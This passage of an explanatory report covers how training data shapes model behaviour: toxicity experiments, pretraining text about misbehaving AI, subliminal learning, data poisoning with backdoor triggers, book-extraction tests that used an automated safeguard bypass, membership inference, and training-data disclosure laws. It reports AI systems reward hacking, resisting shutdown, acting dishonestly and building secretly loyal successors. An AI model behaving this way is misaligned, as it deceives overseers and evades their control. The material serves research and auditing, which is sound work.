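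Adding 4chan text to the training data, up to a share of 20%, made the models' own writing more toxic. It also made the models better at recognising toxic statements about minority groups. To see why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal activity. These classifiers worked better on a model trained with 4chan text.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so a rare concept shares a direction with unrelated ones. More examples give the concept a more distinct direction, and a developer can then suppress it with less damage to the others. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, they showed that a rare pattern became more distinct as its share of the data grew.

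They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, called steering, shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text. Another is post-training on pairs of better and worse answers. An automated classifier scored the resulting text from 0 to 100. The loss, in brackets, measures how badly each model predicts ordinary text.

| Treatment | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
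|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Training on answer pairs | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic than the one trained without it, but became less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering damaged it more, so the fairest comparison is between models with a similar loss. With medium steering, its toxicity score was 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, compared with 19.8 at a loss of 2.88 for the model without 4chan text. Toxicity under steering was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and rose at higher shares.

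The team also attacked the models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 4chan text and 46% of the time on the one trained without it. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance. The models trained with 4chan text also saw more text in total, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra forum conversation and not from its toxicity.

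Both experiments found that filtering makes a model less harmful before any further training, but their results after further training differ. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators only on attractive, safe pictures, yet unsafe output rose in every model. Among the models trained on full-size datasets, it rose most in the one trained without unsafe images, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The models with the cleanest data still did best. In Li and colleagues' experiment, later training reversed the order, but that training was meant to reduce toxicity, while the image fine-tuning was meant to improve appearance.

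A developer who controls the finished product might therefore keep some toxic text and rely on later treatment, such as steering. This is riskier for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can turn the steering off. Filtering also removes harmless pages, as C4's blocklist did, and neither experiment measured that loss.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Many web pages describe AI systems that lie, seek power or refuse to be shut down. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

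One version was trained on ordinary web data. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove most text about AI and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions that each described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in some of the questions. The team kept the other questions' situations out of the documents to test whether any effect carried over to them.

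| Training data | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the documents about well-behaved AI, which greatly reduced bad choices even on the held-back questions. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that didn't extend to those questions. Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed neutral and positive discussion of AI too, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to the removal of negative stories alone. The published error bars reflect different wordings of the prompts, not different training runs. A multiple-choice answer is only a rough guide to what an AI system would do with real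 power.

The benefit of the positive documents persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. As with the toxic text, training on more examples of bad behaviour early on may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

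Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the positive documents only in midtraining, the last 10% of training before post-training. That makes it practical to test the idea on larger models. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models of up to 110 billion parameters.

Researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 examples where the two principles lead to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and put profit first 92% of the time if it had been trained on the others.

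The researchers undid this effect by replacing only 2% of the fine-tuning examples (164) with ones that favoured the opposite principle. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so an auditor who relied on conversation with the model would have missed the change.

The documents also had a limited effect on compliance with rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate. Documents about two such rules raised the largest model's compliance from 19% to 53%. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar limit for a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, where an AI exploits flaws in how its work is graded, as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would stop a model that learned reward hacking from misbehaving in other ways, but it didn't.

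Text about AI can therefore influence a model's default behaviour. Whether this affects the finished assistant depends heavily on the examples used later in training.

### Effects that a reader of the data would miss

In all these experiments, someone reading the added material could have guessed its likely effect. Other training data changes models in ways its content doesn't suggest.

The best-known example is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, a "teacher" model that favours owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists also comes to favour owls, although the lists never mention them. In *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Hughes (2026) reported that violent tendencies can spread this way. The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, which suggests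 that the lists contain patterns specific to the teacher's weights rather than a signal that any model could pick up.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding harmless examples can strengthen the effect of such data. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

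Their explanation is that in the first 5,000 examples, the name Michael always appears together with a request for numbers. The student can't tell which of the two goes with the trait, and tends to link it to the request for numbers. Ordinary conversation contains no such request, so the trait doesn't appear. The additional lists show that number requests without Michael don't go with the trait, so the student links it to the name instead. The researchers describe this with a simple model of the share of the trait that the student picks up:

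L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of examples from the teacher with the trait, n_c is the number of ordinary examples, and q measures how closely the ordinary examples resemble the others, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how much evidence the student needs to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 lists alone give

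L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

Adding 100,000 closely matching lists gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76.

If the added data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. This matches the German experiment, in which adding only general instructions and answers had no effect.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with reward hacking. They trained a model on examples of reward hacking paired with an instruction to game the grading. When given that instruction, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, close to the 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when these examples made up 20% of a mixture with ordinary answers. An auditor who trained a model on only the suspicious examples could therefore wrongly declare them safe. The researchers used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and haven't tested the effect in pretraining.

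*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours in models trained on them, such as threatening the user or acting distressed. The researchers found the datasets through automated searches, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the data. When they fine-tuned five other models with up to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five.

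The team then asked machine learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets and predict a behaviour that each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, was right 86% of the time. It did better than the participants partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets cause. When only the behaviour that the search had targeted counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the participants 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

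Some of the datasets did not reproduce their effect when the team fine-tuned on them again. This is unsurprising, because a search that keeps whatever raises a score will also keep some runs that scored well by chance. Most of the effects are also modest. But the problem also occurs by accident in commercial models. Ye and colleagues mention that a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was found, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

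Social bias can also come from text that looks harmless and would pass a filter that judges each example separately. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that one training pass on apparently benign synthetic text raised a model's measured bias against Muslims by 40 points, while neutral text left it almost unchanged. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models gave discriminatory and unsafe answers after being fine-tuned on examples that were appropriate in their original setting.

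Earlier training can also affect how far such side effects spread. In an experiment with artificial data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of bad answers in pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on bad answers in one narrow subject. On the hardest task, raising the pretraining share from 32.5% to 100% increased the rate of bad answers in other subjects from 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made almost no difference.

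### Deliberate poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a dataset to change the resulting model. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was in the dataset.

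This seems to conflict with Friedrich and colleagues' finding that proportion matters more than number. The difference is probably because a rare trigger appears in almost no other documents, so training on clean data does little to weaken the planted connection. By contrast, every document that mentions a male nurse works against an association between nurses and women, so a few planted pages would probably have much less effect on such a common subject.

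Random sampling is a poor way to detect poisoning. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 2.5% chance of including any of them.

### From small models to frontier models

Almost all the experiments that train models from scratch use much less data than commercial developers do. The DataDecide models trained on 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and the models in the toxic text study trained on at most 26 billion. Tice and colleagues came closest with 550 billion tokens, about a tenth of Olmo 3's mix. The experiments with larger models, such as the one about ships, altered only the later stages of training.

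Results can differ between two small models. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma model picked up the German habit when trained on enough of the teacher's lists alone, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly did so even with 100,000 of them. Frontier models also go through much longer post-training, often with methods that outsiders can't copy. Baines and colleagues expect that their own procedure differs from those of the leading companies. When they replaced fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning in one model, the effect of training on text about the charter shrank from 34 points to 8.

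When Friedrich and colleagues increased the size of their image generator from 1.2 billion to 3.6 billion parameters, the rates of unsafe output hardly changed. But when they gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, the rate rose by about 6 points a year. The newer models may produce more realistic images of whatever users request, or their developers may have filtered the data differently. The researchers could not separate these explanations, because the models differ in many ways and much of their training data is secret.

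## Auditing models whose training data is secret

Outsiders can prompt a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra and read its replies, but they can't search its training data or retrain it on an altered copy of that data. They can still test the model for signs that it was trained on a particular text, and read whatever the developer has disclosed. Both kinds of evidence support only claims about what the data contains.

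### Making a model repeat its training text

The strongest evidence an outsider can get comes from a memorisation test, which checks whether the model can reproduce a passage nearly word for word. The standard version works like this:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens and split it in half.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens and let it continue.
3. Count a success only if its next 50 tokens match the second half exactly.
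4. Repeat this with many passages, and with control passages that the model can't have trained on, such as unpublished text of the same kind and period.

If a model completes 12 of 1,000 passages from a newspaper and none of 1,000 control passages, text from the newspaper was almost certainly in its training data.

Researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can happen by chance. Suppose a model has never seen a passage but gives each correct next token a probability of one half, which is generous for most prose. It would produce seven correct tokens in a row (about five words) with probability 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. In 100 attempts, it has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. For 50 tokens, that chance falls to about 1 in 11 trillion.

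Chatbots are post-trained to answer questions, so they seldom just continue a passage. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to four commercial models. They gave each model the first words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If the reply contained most of the next few words, they kept asking for more until the model refused, it reached the end, or they had made a fixed number of requests. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers used an automated method to get around those models' safeguards.

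The team then calculated

recall = m / |B|,

where |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks. Software found matching runs of words and joined those separated by very small gaps. It dropped anything shorter than 20 words, joined the remaining runs across slightly larger gaps, and finally dropped every block with fewer than 100 matching words.

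| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book reproduced | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, and all four companies have released newer models since. They chose mostly books that an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised. Even so, most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, but Claude reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright.

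A long match between a model's output and a known text shows that the text was in the training data, but not which website it came from. If a model reproduces a whole novel in the right order, that suggests the developer had a full copy, but a famous paragraph could come from any of hundreds of pages that quote it. Researchers who use memorised phrases to look for state-controlled media in a model's training data have the same difficulty identifying the source.

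### A dispute over five-word matches

Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book after fine-tuning on other books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the method behind this figure is invalid. Cooper, who co-led the study of the four commercial models, published the criticism after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence.

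The researchers divided each book into excerpts of a few hundred words. They gave the fine-tuned model a detailed plot summary of each excerpt and had it write the scene 100 times in the author's style. A book with 300 excerpts therefore produced 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. They counted a word in the book as memorised if it belonged to a run of five or more words that also appeared in any output. If one output contained "two cups on the table", every occurrence of that phrase in the book would count as memorised.

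The plot summaries could also reveal some of the wording. The researchers discarded five-word phrases that appeared in the summary, but a summary still gives the model the events in order. They did not run a control, such as applying the same procedure to a novel published after the models' training. If the models had "reproduced" 60% of that novel, most of the headline figure would come from the method.

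Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real. The dispute is therefore about how much of each book the models memorised, which the five-word measure can't establish.

### Why a failed test doesn't show that text was absent

Models memorise only part of their training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes tests of 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that developers have used for training. The amount memorised varied by book and by model.

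Safeguards can also hide what a model has memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter, so its score of 4.0% reflects that refusal as well as how much of the book it had memorised.

Some developers deliberately prevent memorisation. The team behind Apertus, the open Swiss model, leaves about one token in 50 out of the loss calculation, so the model is not trained to predict those tokens and is less able to reproduce long passages. Anyone can confirm that a given page is in the Apertus datasets, but a memorisation test on the model would probably not detect it.

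This limitation matters for research on bias. If a model learned to associate nurses with women from a million pages that each appeared once in its training data, it may not be able to reproduce any of them.

### Membership inference

Membership inference can detect weaker traces. The auditor uses a score calculated from the model's response to a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. The simplest score is the loss, which tends to be lower for text the model was trained on. But a press release full of stock phrases also has a low loss, even if it wasn't in the training data.

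Stronger methods correct for this with reference models. The auditor trains many models similar to the target, some on data that includes the text and some on data without it. One of the best methods, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), then compares

Λ = p(loss | text included) / p(loss | text left out).

Suppose the loss on the clinic's page averages 2.50 in reference models that trained on it and 2.53 in those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in both groups. The target model's loss is 2.49. If the losses follow a normal curve, Λ is about 1.6, so this loss is 1.6 times as likely if the page was in the training data, which is weak evidence that it was.

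Like a hate speech classifier, the test can miss training texts and wrongly flag others. The AUC, a summary measure of its accuracy, is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. If every page behaved like the clinic's, the AUC would be about 0.70. An auditor who allowed a false positive rate of only 1% would then identify about 6% of the training texts.

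### Tests that detected dates

Several studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8 on large models. The researchers did not know exactly what the models had trained on, so they treated text from before a model's cut-off date as training data and newer text as the comparison. But the newer articles also mention recent events, people and products, which can make them harder for the model to predict. A program that only looked for such names could separate the two groups without using the model.

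A fair test of whether a method can detect training data draws two groups of texts at random from the same collection and trains the model on only one. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that existing methods often barely beat guessing in such tests.

To find out whether better methods would help, the researchers trained more than 4,000 models of between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on parts of C4. They used LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. When models saw each document once, as is common in pretraining, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model scored 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference.

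Repeating training data made detection easier. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it. Success at membership inference did not correlate with success at extracting text, so an auditor can't assume that the two tests will give the same answer.

These results are better than an outsider could expect for a closed model. Hayes and colleagues knew the design of the target model and trained the reference models on data from the same source. An outsider usually has neither advantage, couldn't afford to train 128 frontier models, and often can't get the probabilities needed to calculate the loss.

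Newer methods use other signals. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses a model's attention, the internal process that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. This requires access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services don't normally provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses overlapping sequences of words, which an outsider can observe. A high AUC is weak evidence that any new method works unless the comparison texts come from the same period and sources as the training texts.

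Membership inference works markedly better on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones, according to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). Testing whole datasets is also more promising. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers have begun to do this by combining weak signals from many documents. For example, suppose training lowers the loss on each page from a website by 0.05 standard deviations. With 5,000 pages from the site and 5,000 comparison pages, the standard error of the difference in average loss is √(2/5,000), or 0.02 standard deviations, so the effect is 2.5 times the standard error.

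Suitable comparison pages are again hard to find, because a newspaper's unpublished drafts differ from the articles it chose to print. A publisher can solve this in advance by generating 1,000 random sentences, publishing one and keeping the rest private. If a later model predicts the published sentence better than any of the others, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,000. The publisher may have to repeat the sentence on many pages for the model to learn it.

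### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems they offer to Californians. The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, lists twelve topics developers must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and when it collected the data. Developers must also disclose whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and allows general ranges for the amount of data. It exempts systems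 used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and military systems available only to the federal government.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few short paragraphs. It describes the data as trillions of tokens of public, partner, user and synthetic material, some of which may be copyrighted or personal. OpenAI doesn't name any datasets, so an auditor could not choose one to examine.

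AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague.

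A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case. He criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, and the courts have yet to decide whether the law is constitutional.

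California told the appeals court that the summaries give consumers factual information for choosing between products, and that the state may require such information as commercial speech (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). California also says xAI has not identified a specific secret that the company would have to publish. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

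### The EU's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Providers must use a template from the European Commission. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

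The European Commission's template is more specific than the Californian law. Providers must name the large public datasets they used, their web crawlers, and the AI models that generated their synthetic data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that they must also list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, or the top 5% or 1,000 domains for smaller companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or overall.

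The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades the summaries. It had found 39 when enforcement began. None of the providers named the specific websites they crawled, and most cited Common Crawl without giving the release (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). Some wrote only that they "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether they used it.

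By December 2026, AIAL had found 80 training-data summaries and graded 64 of them. It believed another 46 models lacked a required summary. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* notes that the AI Office is investigating compliance and that providers risk fines. Small open developers such as the French company Pleias got the highest grades. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades measure how well a summary helps people exercise their legal rights, so they are only a rough guide to its value for a bias audit.

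### Two summaries compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus v1.5, follow the same template.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, release not given | 18 named datasets |
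| Crawler | GPTBot | Used, but not named |
| Websites crawled | Types of site only | Not given |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Not given |
| Code for preparing the data | Not given | Partly published |
| AIAL grades (transparency, usefulness) | C+, D+ | B+, A+ |

OpenAI discloses in its summary that GPT-6 Astra trained on text from Common Crawl, alt text and some conversations with ChatGPT users, so previous audits of Common Crawl are relevant to the model. The owner of the clinic's website could check whether Common Crawl had saved the page about the nurse. But OpenAI doesn't disclose which releases it used, how it filtered them or what share of the final data they supplied, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the page was in the final data or count how often women appear with "nurse" there.

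OpenAI gives March 2013 to May 2026 as the collection period for its crawled data, although the company did not exist until 2015 and says in its Californian summary that it started collecting data in about 2018. The 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else had saved, but OpenAI does not explain it in either document.

For Apertus, an auditor can download the named datasets and search them. The names also let an auditor draw on earlier audits. One of the image datasets is a recaptioned version of DataComp-1B, a subset of CommonPool, where Hong and colleagues found résumés and identity documents. An auditor would know to check whether any of those images remain. The Swiss team also says it removed pages from sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, including copies saved years before the block.

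The Apertus summary has gaps too. The team answered "yes" to using crawlers and synthetic data but left out the details, and had not yet published the code for preparing the new version's text. The team also says it excludes data under share-alike licences, yet lists one speech dataset as partly under such a licence. It specifies that it used only the permitted parts of two other mixed-licence collections, but doesn't specify this for the speech dataset. An auditor can at least look into the discrepancy, because the dataset is public.

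### Why the data looks the way it does

Even a complete list of a dataset's contents would leave out the decisions behind it. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that people can't hold a developer accountable if they know what it included but not why. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions but later describe the process as if it had been orderly, so readers can't see which alternatives the developers considered or where someone could have objected.

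Crawling is one of Orr's examples. Companies don't disclose how their crawlers find pages or decide which to visit first, although these choices can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. An auditor who found few pages from Nigerian clinics could not tell whether the crawler had missed the others or a filter had removed them.

The published code for Apertus and Olmo 3 partly addresses this criticism, because an auditor can rerun each step and find which one removed the pages. However, the code doesn't record why a developer chose a particular threshold. Those reasons matter less than the data's contents for measuring bias, but they matter when someone wants to challenge a decision or judge whether the developer could have foreseen its effects.

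Orr also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score how much developers disclose. In December 2025, the researchers found that training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly its characteristics and how developers acquire it.

### The case for secrecy, and access without publication

Developers argue that much of a model's advantage over others comes from choosing data well. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This concern is reasonable for a detailed list of sources and proportions, but much less so for summaries like the ones OpenAI has published.

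Publishing exact sources can also create security risks. Attackers would learn which websites to target with poisoned pages. A public list of the illegal images removed from a dataset would help people find those images, as Thiel warned about LAION-5B. Developers could still show the data to an auditor who must keep it confidential.

The AI Office already has some of the necessary powers. It can demand information from providers and evaluate models itself or through outside experts, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*.

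As introduced, California's AB 412 would have let copyright owners request a list of their works in a model's training data and sue a developer that didn't respond for at least $1,000 per violation (California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025)). This would have helped an illustrator looking for their own drawings, but not a researcher studying how a dataset portrays nurses. Mullin's *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (2025) argued that the bill threatened small developers and welcomed its postponement that July. In December 2025, OpenAI told legislators not to require such disclosures (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025)).

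For a bias audit, the developer could run the auditor's searches on its own servers and return only counts and small samples. The auditor could then measure the share of women in images captioned "nurse" without learning which websites supplied the images. The developer could also train small models on altered versions of the data to help the auditor test whether particular data causes a bias.

The auditor would need some assurance that the developer had provided the real training data. A developer could publish a hash of the final dataset before training, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets the auditor confirm later that nobody has changed them. The hash wouldn't prove that the model trained on that dataset alone. A memorisation test is a partial check, because if the model reproduces a distinctive 100-word passage that isn't in the dataset, the developer has left something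 out.

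## State-controlled media: a case traced from source to answer

Governments that control their countries' news media also influence the web text that AI developers collect. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this influence reaches commercial chatbots' answers. It combines six studies, five about China and one covering 37 other countries, because no single method could connect secret training data with a model's behaviour.

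The researchers needed text that the Chinese government had certainly helped produce, so they used two collections. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers call both "state-coordinated media" and avoid the word "propaganda", which people often use as an insult.

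### Copied passages in a Chinese web corpus

The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a public dataset in 167 languages built from Common Crawl. The team compared each of its 189 million Chinese documents with the state-coordinated articles, using sequences of five words. If one counts each sequence once, the similarity of documents A and B is

shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B).

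The threshold for a match was 0.2, so a web page with 2,000 sequences and an article with 500 would need 200 in common. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of them, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

In the Chinese part of CulturaX, more than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the average rate.

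Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. An auditor who searched for official outlets' web addresses would therefore have missed most of the copied text. Some newspapers have to print the scripts, and other sites then reuse the wording.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to 1. This headline figure is generous because it compares documents identified by copied text with pages identified by web address. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

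A match shows only that a page shares a passage with the state's writing, and doesn't mean that the page praises the government. Many matching pages contain several unrelated items, only one of which shares a passage with an official article. A foreign news report that quotes a scripted article could also match. The search can also miss some state influence, because the two collections cover only part of what the state writes, and criticism that censors deleted before the crawl isn't in the corpus.

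### Phrases that commercial models can complete

The second study used a memorisation test to look for the same material in the training data of commercial models. The team selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and about 1,000 typical of the other pages. It gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each reply with the real ending.

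A reply counted as memorised if

(characters to insert, delete or replace) / (length of the longer text) < 0.4.

This allows up to seven changes in a 20-character ending, which is much looser than the usual test, which requires 50 tokens to match exactly. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. A stricter threshold of 0.2 cut the rates for state phrases by about half.

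Official slogans are formulaic, so a model might guess the ending without having seen it. To check, the researchers looked up how each opening continues in a sample of 9.5 million Chinese web documents. They measured the variety of endings with entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of cases with a particular ending. H is zero if the opening always continues in the same way. This was true of 44% of the ordinary openings but only 6% of the state ones. The models therefore completed the state phrases at least as often even though they were harder to guess.

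The models had very probably trained on this wording. The test can't show how much of it was in their training data, and a model that can finish a slogan may still criticise the government when asked to assess it.

### Further training on scripted news

The third study tested causation. The team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text. It trained three separate copies on up to 64,000 documents each:

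- newspaper articles written from government scripts;
- other articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, with everything resembling state-coordinated media removed.

It then fine-tuned every version on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that the models could answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 Chinese questions about China with those of the original Llama 2, which had received the same fine-tuning. A result of 50% would mean no change.

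After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Waight and colleagues report that all three sets of documents made answers more favourable, with scripted articles having the largest effect, other state-controlled news a smaller one, and general web pages the smallest. The effect of government scripting is therefore the difference between the effects of scripted articles and other state-controlled news, which is smaller than the full rise from 50% to almost 80%.

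The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the order. The original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news also answered no, and called China a democracy.

Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which share some written characters, and therefore tokens, with Chinese. English answers changed less. This difference is the basis for the later studies, which compare a model's answers across languages.

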